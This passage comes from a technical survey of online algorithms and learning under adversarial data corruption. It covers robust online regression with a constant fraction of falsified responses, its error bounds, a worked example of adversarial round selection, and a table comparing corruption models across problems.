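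With a million customers and a one per cent sample, log₂(k/p) is 6.6 for one false item and 13.3 for 100. If all 10,000 sampled items are false, it reaches 19.9, which equals log₂n, and the sample is no help. Corruption multiplies the cost, as in the multi-layer race for bandits, but only by a logarithm of k. In set cover, the algorithm must buy sets that together contain every arriving element, and the ratio is of order log(k/p)·log m + log n for m available sets.

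### Regression when a constant fraction of responses is false

Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, study a learner that predicts a number in each round from a list of features. An adversary chooses the features and can react to the learner's past predictions. The true response is a fixed linear function of the features plus noise of scale σ. With probability η, the adversary replaces the response with any number. The score is the sum of squared differences between the learner's predictions and the noiseless true responses. For η below one half, their algorithm keeps it to order

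σ²η² log(1/η)·T,

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. With σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the average error per round tends to about 0.023, ignoring constants. No algorithm can bring it below order σ²η², or 0.01.

This limit does not depend on R, the size of the largest true response. That independence matters when the noise is much smaller than the responses. Chen and colleagues prove that every method that minimizes a convex loss, including the Huber loss that Tani and Futami use against heavy-tailed noise, can have an error of order at least η³Rσ, which grows with R. Their algorithm alternates between ordinary least squares and giving suspicious observations less weight.

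If the adversary can choose which rounds to corrupt, the learner may be unable to avoid a large error. Suppose the single feature is 0 in 90 per cent of rounds and 1 in the rest, and the weight is either R or −R. Only the rounds with feature 1 contain information about the weight, and an adversary who may falsify any ten per cent of the responses can falsify all of these. The learner cannot tell the two weights apart, so its average error is of order ηR², which is 1,000 for η = 0.1 and R = 100. The confidence weights for linear bandits tolerate an adversary who picks the rounds, but only because a budget limits the total size of the changes.

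The regression method also yields a contextual bandit algorithm for K actions. Its clean regret is of order ση√(K log(1/η))·T plus smaller terms. This grows linearly in T, which is unavoidable when the corruption rate is constant.

### Which bandit guarantees carry over

The best bandit algorithms do not need to know the corruption budget, and they withstand adversaries who react to past play. The budget adds a term to their regret instead of multiplying it. In the table, only the one-pass mean, the sample of the future and online regression have a corruption limit that can be compared with the bandit budget.

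| Problem | What is limited | Can the algorithm do without the limit? | Effect of the limit on the guarantee | Can the adversary react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive streams | nothing, all items are genuine | there is none | none, but robustness needs more memory | yes, to every published answer |
| Mean in one pass | fraction ε of the distribution | no | additive error that never vanishes | no |
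| Correctly labelled injections | nothing, but labels must be true | there is none | none | yes if the distribution is known, otherwise only for some classes |
| Sample of the future | k false items in the sample | the guarantee is for a given k | multiplies the cost by about log(k/p) | yes, to the sample |
| Online regression | probability η of a false response | no, it needs an upper limit on η | additive, but proportional to T | yes, but it cannot choose the rounds |
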